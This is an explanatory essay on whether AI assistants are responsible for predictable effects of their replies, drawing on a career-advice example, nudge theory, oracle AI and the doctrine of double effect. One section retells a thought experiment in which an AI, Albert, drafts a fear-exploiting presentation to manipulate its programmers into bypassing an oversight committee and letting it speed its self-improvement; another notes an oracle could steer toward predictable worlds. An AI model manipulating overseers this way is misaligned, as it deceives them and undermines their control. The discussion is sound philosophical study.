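# Foreseeable influence: is an AI assistant responsible for the effects on users that it can predict?

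## What is foreseeable influence, and where does the question come from?

Foreseeable influence is influence on a person that a speaker could have predicted before speaking. The idea matters for AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models, because an assistant can produce many different replies to one message and may be able to predict how the user would react to each. If it can, whichever reply it sends takes the place of others with different predicted effects. People disagree about whether the assistant has thereby chosen the effect, and about whether the assistant, its developer or the user is responsible for what happens next.

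Suppose a user with a permanent job in a county planning office has wanted for years to work for herself as an illustrator. She has eight months of savings and asks an AI assistant whether to resign. The assistant could reply accurately in several ways. It could start with her savings and use her figures to work out the month they will run out. It could start with her passing remark that she has dreaded Monday mornings for three years. Or it could offer no view and ask what she would need to see by next summer to think that leaving had been right. Suppose the assistant can also predict that she will probably stay after the first reply, probably resign after the second, and put off the decision after the third.

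People bring such decisions to assistants. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examined a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of them, and 26% of those conversations were about work and careers. One bad reply Anthropic describes is telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The company concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

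Studies that do look at what people think or do afterwards have mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it, though self-reports are weaker evidence than records of what people did. The randomized trial behind *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) is closer to the planning officer's case. Soh and colleagues ran it first with college students and then with a national online sample. Some participants worked through career exercises in conversation with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, others in a plain journaling interface, and those who talked with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. By contrast, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had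 people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice at all. Participants judged the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but they gave much the same in all three groups. So a reply may not influence its reader, and even one that people find persuasive may not change what they do.

### The terms, applied to the job example

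Influence means any difference that a reply makes to what a user believes, wants, feels or does. The word does not imply blame. The participants in the career trial may have been right to hold their plans more loosely, and a planning officer who learns that her savings will run out in March has also been influenced, in a way most people would welcome.

An effect is foreseeable if the assistant or its developer could predict it with reasonable care, whether or not either of them did. It is foreseen if one of them had predicted it by the time the assistant chose its reply. Many foreseeable effects may go unforeseen, and new evidence can make more effects foreseeable. For example, now that the career trial is public, the developer of a similar tool could predict that some users will be less sure of their plans after using it, even if nobody at the company has read about the trial.

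An intended effect is one that the assistant aims at, as an end or as a means to an end. If it picks the Mondays reply to make the user angry with her employer, because angry people resign, then it intends both the anger and the resignation. A side effect is one that the assistant foresees or could foresee but does not aim at. If it picks the savings reply because her question was mostly about money, and predicts that she will sleep badly after reading it, then the lost sleep is a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, sometimes permits a person to cause a harm as a side effect when it would forbid aiming at that harm.

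A machine's aims can be hard to identify, so it also helps to classify influence by how the reply was selected. Influence is chosen if it helps explain, through the model's reasoning or its training, why the model gave this reply rather than another. Otherwise, it is incidental. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on user ratings, and users give high ratings to replies that leave them feeling certain. The planning officer's new certainty would then be chosen influence, even if the assistant's reasoning never mentioned it.

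An assistant can foresee its effects on a user only if it has a user model, which is whatever it represents about her that lets it predict her reactions. This need not be a file or a separate component. Language models infer attributes of their users from ordinary conversation and adapt their replies accordingly, as *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes. In one of the paper's examples, changing a model's inferred income level for a user from middle to low shifts its travel suggestions towards cheaper options. Such an inference can shape the reply even if it is wrong about the user.

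The system in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) explicitly forecasts what a user will do, which goes further than estimating her income. Its transition model, written $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, gives the probability that the user is in state $s_t$ at this turn of the conversation, given her state $s_{t-1}$ and the system's action $a_{t-1}$ at the previous turn. In the job example, the earlier state might be "undecided and anxious" and the action "open with the savings". Changing the action changes the predicted distribution over what she will be inclined to do. A system that runs this calculation for each candidate reply has, in effect, a table of predicted influences.

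### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility. Under the control condition, the person must have had enough freedom or control in acting. Under the epistemic condition, or knowledge condition, they must have been suitably aware of what they were doing. In the entry's main example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. His excuse is much weaker if he did not bother to read a warning sign above the button, because most philosophers think that blameworthy ignorance excuses only partly or not at all.

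Prediction matters for the knowledge condition. The entry distinguishes four things that John might need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him. An assistant that compares the likely reactions to several replies has information about the consequences and the alternatives, so it, or its developer, can no longer claim that nobody could have known.

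Philosophers agree less on how much foresight the condition requires. Some think John must have believed that an injury of just this kind could follow, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. In the planning officer's case, the first view would require the prediction "she will resign", and the second only "this will unsettle her". Philosophers also tend to require that an effect was reasonably foreseeable, rather than actually foreseen, and on that version an assistant that made no prediction might still not be excused. When they do require actual foresight, they tend to analyse it as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. The agent does not have to be certain. The definition of a foreseen effect requires only a prediction, which avoids the further question of whether a language model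 has beliefs.

A more radical dissent appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The philosopher Zimmerman denies that consequences, even foreseen ones, add to a person's blame. On this view, all the blame attaches to the decision to do wrong. If Zimmerman is right, a reckless reply to the planning officer is equally blameworthy whether she resigns or closes the window and forgets about it. Prediction could still matter, but only by making the decision to send the reply worse.

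The control condition is hard to apply for a different reason. The assistant controls what it writes, but the user decides whether to submit a letter of resignation.

### Albert and the two presentations

Douglas Reay posted an early statement of the problem, *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 8 August 2014. "Friendly" was the forum's word for an AI that reliably acts for the good of humans. Reay's character Albert is a young AI whose programmers let it improve its abilities slowly, under close supervision. Albert wants to be friendly, which includes being open with the programmers about its thinking.

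Albert, an AI, discovers that a Japanese financial company is letting another AI, Bertram, improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it, with dangerous results, and that the programmers ought to let Albert speed up. It prepares a presentation that is as accurate and neutral as it can make it, but predicts that the programmers won't act quickly, because they have signed a contract that requires an oversight committee to approve any acceleration. So Albert drafts a second version, which uses phrases that echo horror films the programmers have seen and an argument that exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth. It predicts that this version will work. Reay asks which version a truly friendly AI would show.

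The frightening version works through fear and a mathematical misunderstanding, a fault that has little to do with prediction. That makes Albert's dilemma easier than the planning officer's case, where every candidate reply is accurate. In the discussion under the post, one commenter objected that the story was inconsistent, because an AI able to predict with certainty that people would regret a decision should also be able to explain to them why. Another, writing as VAuroch, answered that people can understand evidence perfectly and still be too little moved by it, for example because no presentation makes it feel real enough. The AI would then have to manipulate them to bring their feelings into line with the logic. VAuroch did not consider this extreme, since by the same reasoning even choosing slides over plain text is manipulation if the AI has worked out that the response will differ.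 In general, VAuroch wrote, someone who can reliably predict your actions "cannot help but manipulate you", because giving you any information will influence you in a known way.

Manipulation ordinarily means influencing someone by illegitimate means, often by bypassing their reasoning, and philosophers dispute whether it requires intention. VAuroch uses the word much more broadly. A man who tells his wife that it is raining, knowing that she will take an umbrella, has knowingly influenced her, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. VAuroch's argument supports a narrower claim, that a reliable predictor who says anything at all will have influence that it foresees. That is still uncomfortable for anyone who hoped that a neutral presentation would have no influence to account for.

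Several commenters wanted to stop Albert much earlier. One proposed that the AI should commit in advance never to manipulate its programmers. The commenter reasoned that in most situations the AI might face, manipulation does harm by making it less trustworthy, so a binding rule does better on average, even if the AI ends up in the rare situation where manipulation would have helped. Reay's scenario is meant to be that rare situation. Others asked how the AI could know the commitment was worth making without simulating what would happen without it, and whether the commitment should lapse once the AI had become far wiser than any human. One reply was that this is when the AI is most dangerous. A rule against manipulation also needs a definition of manipulation, and under VAuroch's definition the AI could follow the rule only by saying nothing.

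A stricter proposal was that a friendly AI should not simulate ways to manipulate people at all. One commenter imagined internal safeguards that would suspend Albert as soon as it began to optimise over predictions of its programmers' reactions. The best reply in the thread was that an AI has to ask its programmers questions to learn their values, and must predict their responses to ask good ones, so the safeguard would need a way to distinguish this from plotting. The same difficulty arises for the planning officer, because an assistant that could not predict which explanation of her finances she would understand would be a poor adviser, yet that prediction may also show which way the explanation will push her.

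The problem was still open twelve years later. In May 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems modelled on the brain, returned to it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes points out that even true facts can change what a person wants, and argues that the better an agent can model people, the less coherent it is to say that the agent is or is not manipulating them. On this account, people intuitively call an act manipulated when its causes lead back to someone else's will instead of the person's own. They picture the will as having no causes, but a good enough predictor sees causes behind all of it. Byrnes also considers an AI with no preference about what its listeners end up wanting, and rejects it because nobody explains a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the other person understands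 it. The post ends without a usable definition of manipulation. Some cases can still be clear without a sharp boundary, and Albert's horror-film slides are among the clearest.

### Causing, aiming and answering

VAuroch's sentence starts with what a predictor knows, moves to what it does to people, and ends with an accusation against it. This raises three questions that need different evidence.

Whether the assistant causes an effect depends on what would have happened with another reply, or with none. If the planning officer was going to resign on Friday anyway, the Mondays reply did not cause her to resign, even if the assistant predicted it accurately. Transcripts cannot show what would have happened otherwise, so experiments with a comparison group, like the one by Maier and colleagues, are worth running.

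Whether the assistant aims at the effect depends on why it sent this reply. One assistant might bring up her Mondays to get her to quit. Another might bring them up because she had asked it to remind her why she wanted to leave. The words, the prediction and the resignation could be the same in both cases.

Whether the assistant or someone else is responsible for the effect depends on who had control and knowledge. A developer may be responsible for resignations that nobody intended if modest testing would have revealed the pattern. An assistant built to talk people out of their jobs, or its developer, would deserve criticism even if the planning officer read its reply and did not resign.

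## If every reply has a predictable effect, is every reply a choice of effect?

In one sense it is. An assistant that can predict a user's reactions cannot reply without also settling how likely each reaction now is. The argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant has several permissible replies to a message.
2. For each reply, it can predict how likely the user is to end up in different situations. The notation for this prediction is $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{reply}, \text{user})$, and it differs between at least some of the replies.
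3. The assistant must send one reply or stay silent, and it can predict the effects of silence too.
4. Therefore, whatever the assistant does, it selects one predicted distribution of outcomes over others.

A permissible reply can't be a lie, but accurate replies can still have very different effects. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives a medical example. People are far more likely to agree to a risky operation when told that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead, and the wording affects doctors too. A surgeon who knows this still has to describe the operation in some way.

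In the planning officer's case, suppose the assistant predicts how likely she is to have resigned a year from now. The chance is 30% if it opens with her savings (reply A), 45% if it asks what she would need to see by next summer (reply B), 60% if it opens with her dread of Mondays (reply C), and 40% if it declines to answer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the assistant can't avoid having a predictable effect by declining to answer. If it refused for fear of pushing her out of a secure job, she would be more likely to resign than if it had sent reply A.

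### Neutral compared with what?

It is tempting to say that the assistant should send the most neutral reply, meaning the one that influences her least. But influence is a difference, so measuring it requires a baseline, and there are several to choose from. Suppose that she would have had a 50% chance of resigning if she had never opened the chat. (A refusal makes her a little more cautious, because she reads it as a warning.)

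| Option | Chance of resigning | Compared with silence (40%) | Compared with the average of A, B and C (45%) | Compared with never asking (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: savings | 30% | −10 points | −15 points | −20 points |
| B: question | 45% | +5 points | 0 | −5 points |
| C: Mondays | 60% | +20 points | +15 points | +10 points |
| Silence | 40% | 0 | −5 points | −10 points |

Reply B makes her more likely to resign than silence would, but less likely than if she had never asked. Compared with the average of the three replies, it has no effect on how likely she is to resign.

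Silence is a reasonable baseline because the assistant can actually choose it when the planning officer's message arrives. The case where she never asks is a better baseline for judging whether the product as a whole makes people quit their jobs. The average is harder to defend because it depends on which replies are on the list. Nothing about her determines which baseline is right, so anyone who calls a reply neutral has picked one, perhaps without noticing.

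A more appealing baseline might be what she would decide with good information and plenty of time. However, the information has to reach her in some form, and the form may affect what she decides. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, raise this problem for employers' retirement savings plans. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employers enrolled workers automatically and let them opt out. An employer who wants to respect workers' preferences can't discover them just by watching what they choose, because their choices depend partly on the default. Requiring every worker to decide doesn't solve the problem either, because it produces more enrolment than an opt-in plan and less than automatic enrolment. Reply B is a bit like that requirement, because it leaves the thinking to her and still has an effect.

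Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that most people will sometimes go the same way whatever the default is. Some users would also resign, or stay, whatever the assistant wrote. For such a user, every reply has the same predicted distribution of outcomes, so the assistant has no choice of effect.

Grill's argument in *Expanding the Nudge* (2014) counts against giving silence special treatment simply because it leaves things as they are, at least in artificial surroundings. Grill argues that if someone can change the setting in which people choose without sacrificing anything, then leaving it alone needs justification in the same way as changing it. Grill makes a possible exception for untouched wilderness, which does not embody anyone's attempt to influence us. A chat assistant's refusal is very different from wilderness, because a company trained the model and had some say in when and how it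 refuses.

Suppose a developer settles on silence as the baseline anyway, and tells the assistant to choose the helpful reply whose predicted effect is closest to that of silence. The assistant will send reply B, because 45% is closer to 40% than 30% or 60% is. That may be a sensible policy, but the assistant will have picked the reply for its predicted effect. The search for a neutral reply was supposed to avoid this kind of chosen influence.

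### Predict-O-Matic and the random pick

If no reply is neutral, the assistant could leave the choice to chance. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, considers this idea in his 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A start-up is building a machine to predict everything, which its founder expects people to use at home like a search engine. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and they will rise, and if it predicts a fall, they will fall. The founder insists that the machine is impartial. The intern replies that it will predict these reactions too, and that several predictions will often be valid, each leading to a different future, so it needs some way to choose between them.

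The founder suggests that the machine could pick a prediction at random. This horrifies the intern, who thinks the fate of nations may one day depend on what the machine says. The intern wants to teach it human values so that it can pick the prediction that leads to the best future. The founder rejects this too, because if the public found out that the company had given the machine values for selecting the future, people would see it as a manipulator however honest it was. The founder finally decides that the machine will give the answer with the smallest expected error and break ties alphabetically.

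That rule favours some futures over others, even though it sounds objective. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss the same stock-market problem for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. An oracle that optimises for accuracy and accounts for its own influence has an incentive to give the prediction that makes the world easiest to predict. They note that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. The machine would still steer towards predictability even though the founder has avoided writing down any human values.

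Picking at random avoids that particular danger. It doesn't avoid fixing a distribution of effects, as a little arithmetic shows. If the assistant sends reply $r_i$ with probability $q_i$, then

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{random pick}, \text{user}) = \sum_i q_i \, P(\text{outcome} \mid r_i, \text{user}).$$

If the assistant picks A, B or C with equal chances, the planning officer's chance of resigning is (30 + 45 + 60) / 3 = 45%. Among a thousand users just like her, about 450 would resign, compared with 300 if the assistant always sent reply A and 600 if it always sent reply C. A developer could work this out before installing the random rule. If the assistant drafts a second version of reply C, also at 60%, and picks from four drafts, her chance rises to 48.75%. Choosing at random therefore leaves the decision to whoever draws up the list and sets the odds.

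Picking a reply at random does reassure anyone who distrusts the assistant's aims. If a coin toss gives the planning officer reply C, nobody chose it in order to make her resign. But she may get reply C even if her question was almost entirely about money, and most people would call that bad advice.

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (2025), the philosophers Ivanković and Moles add a practical objection to randomising. A cafeteria that randomised its layout might put iron-supplemented food in the best spot, which would endanger people with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. A sensible manager would therefore rule out the harmful layouts before choosing one at random. But the manager would then have little reason to keep the useless layouts, and removing those too would mean choosing effects again. An assistant's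 developer would be in the same position, since hardly anyone would want the assistant to pick at random from a list that included cruel replies.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a prediction can influence people even if little thought went into it. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants did the same choice task five times and learned after each round whether an AI had predicted their choice correctly. Although the AI followed a fixed policy throughout, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour drifted towards the predictions. Career advice is not quite like this, since participants saw explicit forecasts of their own behaviour, but the result is a reason not to assume that an arbitrary output is harmless.

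Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a more careful attempt to remove the choice. A founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. An answer $p$ is self-consistent if it is still correct once people have heard it:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{answer} = p) = p.$$

Suppose this holds for 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Then the oracle could honestly give any of the three, and the founder's question does not determine which. Heitzig worries that a capable system could exploit this freedom to choose, but does not object to the answer influencing the founder, since people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn.

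Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities by a rule laid down in advance. Let $f(C')$ be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set $C'$. The oracle reports the smallest set $C$ for which

$$C = \{ f(C') : C' \subseteq C \}.$$

The founder can narrow the answer down however she likes and act on the narrower version, and the result will still be within the set. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has no choice left to make.

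The answer still depends on the baseline, though. In Heitzig's worked example, the start-up has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the refusal baseline of 0.4 is below 0.8, the threshold that separates the pessimistic outcomes from the optimistic ones. Another rule includes every self-consistent answer and gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. If the oracle announces that range, the chance of success is about 0.41. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the rules is a real decision, but the designer makes it openly and in advance. That is an improvement if the fear is that the oracle has hidden aims, but the answer still has an effect.

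### Unavoidable influence and deliberate influence

People debated the same problem in public policy long before chat assistants existed. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably steers people without taking any away. Thaler and Sunstein's standard example is a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, or at random, or to make them as obese as possible. In their longer paper, Sunstein and Thaler add a fourth strategy, giving customers what they would choose on their own, but object that customers may have no settled preference for her to follow. They conclude that she may as well help, since she has to put the food in some order, and they call the opposing position "a literal nonstarter".

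Sunstein (2024) still holds that some choice architecture (the design of the setting in which people choose) is inevitable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It argues that systems that structure interaction are never neutral, and that responsibility extends to the design of the interactions in which people form their preferences.

Critics mostly accept that influence is unavoidable, but deny that this settles whether deliberate influence is acceptable. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the best-known reply in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They grant that if shaping someone's choice is unavoidable, it must be permissible. But they think intent matters, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They also admit that honest persuasion may succeed because of a warm smile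 instead of a sound argument, but they think a person who offers facts and valid arguments still has a very different aim from one who exploits the listener's inattention.

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, compare the inevitability argument to saying that because everyone must die someday, one is justified in killing. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can refrain from killing, whereas the cafeteria director has to put the food in some order. But Hansen and Jespersen are right that the argument has a gap. Even if the planning officer must have some chance of resigning, it doesn't follow that the chance had to be 60%.

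Ivanković and Moles try to defend a narrower version of the inevitability argument, and theirs is the closest to the case of an assistant. They imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can reliably predict the effects of every layout, including the one she inherited. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she answers that she has to pick some layout and will know roughly what it does whichever she picks. Naïve Bill, by contrast, understands the effects of only one layout and uses it. The customer has a better complaint against Bill, because he could have picked a different one. A third manager, James, takes over a cafeteria where the staff happened to set up Carolyn's layout without knowing its effects. James knows them and leaves the layout in place, and Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between this and what Carolyn did.

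They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of control. Carolyn and Bill both control the layout, but a manager controls its effects on people only if the manager can also predict them. An assistant that has predictions for A, B, C and silence is in Carolyn's position. The numbered argument does establish that the assistant has some control over how likely the planning officer is to resign, although the decision remains hers.

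The argument does not establish that the assistant picked the reply because of its effect. Grill gives the example of a park designer who decides purely on cost and beauty. The designer may foresee that a Zen garden will encourage meditation, but doesn't choose it for that reason. Concluding that an assistant chose its influence requires the further premise that the predicted effect helped explain the selection. One test is whether the assistant, or the process that trained it, would have favoured a different reply if the assistant had instead predicted 60% for the savings reply and 30% for the Mondays reply. Finding out takes evidence about the model or its training, which the argument doesn't include.

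*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related distinction among three things an AI agent needs, which are room to act, intelligence, and goal-directedness. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. An assistant that selects among replies with known effects has the room to act and some of the intelligence, but that doesn't show that it prefers that she resign.

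To show that a reply is manipulative, one has to show something about how it influences the user, for example that it bypasses the user's reasoning. Sunstein points out that a GPS promotes human agency even though it affects where people drive. Even deliberate influence can be innocent. Grill sees nothing wrong with choosing a warning sign because it is more likely than another to make people careful.

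Blame requires still more. Since every option the assistant has will have some predicted effect on the planning officer, it can't be at fault merely for sending a reply that has one. Ivanković and Moles defend Carolyn in this way, but hold that she must still answer for which layout she picked. To blame the assistant or its developer, a critic would have to show that reply C was worse than another reply the assistant could have sent, that there was no good enough reason for sending it, and that whoever is blamed is a fit target for blame.

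Ivanković and Moles go further, suggesting that when predictions are reliable, it makes little moral difference whether an effect is intended or merely foreseen. That doesn't follow just because some effect is inevitable. Carolyn can't avoid foreseeing what each layout will do, but she can still have better or worse reasons for picking one, and Hausman and Welch's complaint is about those reasons.

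### What if the predictions are uncertain?

A sceptic could accept all of this for Carolyn but deny that it applies to assistants, because nobody can really predict whether a particular person will resign. How well assistants predict people is an empirical question, but the argument doesn't require certainty. Its second premise is about probabilities, which can also reflect doubt about the predictions.

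Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that its figures are right and a 30% chance that nothing it writes makes any difference, in which case she has a 40% chance of resigning. Its prediction for reply A becomes 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% = 33%. The same calculation gives 43.5% for reply B and 54% for reply C. The gap between A and C shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21. Even if the assistant gives its figures only a 10% chance of being right, the gap is still 3 points, or 30 more expected resignations per thousand users like her with reply C than with reply A.

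Some kinds of doubt do remove the gap. If the assistant thinks it is as likely as not to have the figures for A and C swapped, its estimate for both replies is 45%. The replies may still affect her very differently, but the assistant doesn't know which reply has which effect, so it can't be choosing between those effects. It is in the same position as Naïve Bill with the layouts he doesn't understand. The effects might still be foreseeable if the assistant's developer could discover the difference by testing.

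Ivanković and Moles treat inevitability as a threshold. A manager who has a "fairly good idea" of what each option does meets it, but predicting the effects of only some options is not enough. For an assistant, it seems more natural to treat foreseen control over the outcome as a matter of degree, equal to the difference it expects between the effects of its possible replies.

They also note that Carolyn can predict how a layout will shift her customers' choices overall without knowing what the man who complained will eat. Casino designers likewise can't tell when a particular gambler will leave the roulette table, but they can arrange things so that most gamblers lose money. A developer whose assistant advises thousands of people about their jobs might not know what the planning officer will do, but still know that more people would resign if the assistant talked about Mondays instead of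 savings.

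## What does the doctrine of double effect say, and does it survive its critics?

Carolyn, the cafeteria manager who can predict the effects of every layout, will foresee some bad effects whichever one she picks. Under the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. The doctrine is the best-known attempt to explain why causing a harm that one merely foresees might be less serious than causing it intentionally.

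Catholic theologians developed the doctrine, and secular philosophers took it up in the twentieth century, mostly to argue about war, medicine and abortion. It has since lost support. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, judged that it had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers and recalled submissions to the journal *Ethics* that dismissed it in a footnote. McMahan still thinks the idea behind it is right.

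### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Discussions of double effect usually start with an article in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 64, a. 7), where the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asks whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense. Augustine had denied that a private person may kill to avoid being killed. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, and that the person may intend only one of them, while the other is "beside the intention". Defending yourself, for example, may both save your life and kill your attacker. Aquinas holds that the moral character of an act depends on what the person intends, so the act isn't unlawful if you intend to save your life.

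Aquinas sets two limits on self-defence. A defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention. A private person also may not intend to kill, even to defend himself. Only someone with public authority, such as a soldier, may do that, and even a soldier sins if he acts out of private hatred. The next article adds that a man who kills by accident is still guilty if he didn't take due care, so for Aquinas a lack of intention is not enough to excuse a killing.

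Scholars disagree about how much of the later doctrine this contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests that Aquinas may only have meant that a defender shouldn't let killing become his goal, because he would then fight more viciously than he needs to. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it unlawful to foreseeably cause the deaths of innocent people, even unintentionally. If so, the article is poor support for the most common use of the doctrine, which is to defend military attacks that kill bystanders.

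Later theologians turned the idea into a list of conditions. In the version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, a person may perform an act that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect only if all four of these hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
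4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the conditions with two bomber pilots. In McMahan's version, both fight on the just side of a war, and both bomb the same military facility, destroying it and a children's hospital next door. They expect the same deaths and the same victory, but their aims differ. The tactical bomber (some writers call him the strategic bomber) wants to destroy the facility, which will give his side a decisive advantage. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering, and he targets the facility only because blowing it up is the surest way to destroy the hospital.

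Bombing a military facility in a just war is acceptable in itself to anyone who isn't a pacifist, so both pilots can claim to meet the first condition. The tactical bomber intends to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber intends the children's deaths, even if he regrets them and would rather win some other way. The terror bomber's plan also depends on the deaths as a means to victory, whereas the tactical bomber's would work just as well if the hospital were empty. Both face the same question of whether victory is a serious enough reason to allow the deaths. If it is, the tactical bomber meets all four conditions, and the terror bomber fails the two on intention and means.

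The conditions on intention and means are distinct, because a harm can bring about the good result without anyone intending it to. Suppose the tactical bomber destroys the facility, but the enemy surrenders out of grief for the children before losing it has made any difference. The deaths have then produced the victory, although he never planned this. Hardly anyone would blame him more for this accident, which is a good reason to ask, as McMahan does, whether a person *intends* the harm as a means.

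In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the usual story leaves out too much detail. The two pilots' circumstances may differ, which could explain why we judge them differently. McMahan's version partly answers this objection by giving both pilots the same target, bombs and victims.

### What the doctrine doesn't excuse

Under the doctrine, causing a harm can be wrong even when people don't aim at it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares merchants who sell cooking oil that they know is poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers aim at the deaths. But Foot points out that the merchants are murderers too, and that supporters of the doctrine can agree, because earning a living is nowhere near a good enough reason to poison people.

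Proportion isn't enough either if the person could have done less harm. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that those who cause foreseen harm must accept some extra risk or burden themselves to reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the tactical bomber. The Red Cross's rules of war require armies to warn civilians of attacks where circumstances permit, and to take all feasible precautions, yet philosophers who discuss the bomber rarely ask whether he did so. Some critics conclude that specific duties like these are enough to justify the attack, and that the doctrine adds nothing. That seems too strong, because a duty to warn civilians doesn't explain what a terror bomber does wrong when his victims couldn't have escaped anyway.

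The doctrine's standard medical example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. The encyclopedia's entry cites reviews which found that opioids, used properly for pain, can't be expected to hasten death. Believing that they do may have led some doctors to undertreat pain. The example shows that people can use the doctrine to excuse a side effect when they should first have checked that it was real.

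### Foot's puzzle about the judge and the tram driver

Foot explains why anyone would accept a doctrine that sounds so odd. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one man. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Now suppose that rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. One person would again die instead of five, but most people are appalled by the idea. The doctrine explains the difference, because the judge needs the innocent man to die and the driver doesn't need anyone to die.

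The doctrine also offers some protection against blackmail. Suppose a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one. If only the number of victims mattered, he could make torture your duty by threatening something worse. The doctrine lets you refuse because you would only foresee the torture of the five, while the tyrant would intend it. *What have I done?* similarly defends the doctrine as part of what separates terrorists who kill their hostages from the authorities who refused to pay the ransom.

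Foot once found these arguments conclusive, but in the 1967 paper she rejects them in favour of another explanation. She distinguishes negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them, and argues that negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help five others. You may refuse the tyrant because your duty not to torture is stricter than your duty to stop someone else from torturing.

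Foot tests the explanations with a case where they lead to different verdicts. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect, since it would be of no use to anyone. Foot thinks making the gas would still be wrong, and her distinction explains why: the hospital would be injuring one patient to help five others. A supporter of the doctrine can't easily reply that the harm is out of proportion, because the tram case also weighs one death against five.

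The gas case shows that the doctrine can't be the whole of morality on this subject. But it doesn't show that intention is irrelevant, because an act can be wrong for more than one reason. In a 1985 essay, *Morality, Action and Outcome*, Foot wrote that she had been wrong to think the distinction irrelevant to moral judgement.

### Is a foreseen effect simply an intended one?

An older objection is that the doctrine rests on a misuse of the word "intend". In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham calls a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it did not help cause the act. His example is King William II of England, who died when Sir Walter Tyrrel shot him on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel killed him out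 of hatred, or to rob the body, the death was directly intentional. If Tyrrel was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was still intentional, but only obliquely.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, drops even this distinction in exact moral discussion. He counts a consequence as intended if the person foresees it as certain or probable, because nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen harm by pleading that they didn't want it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

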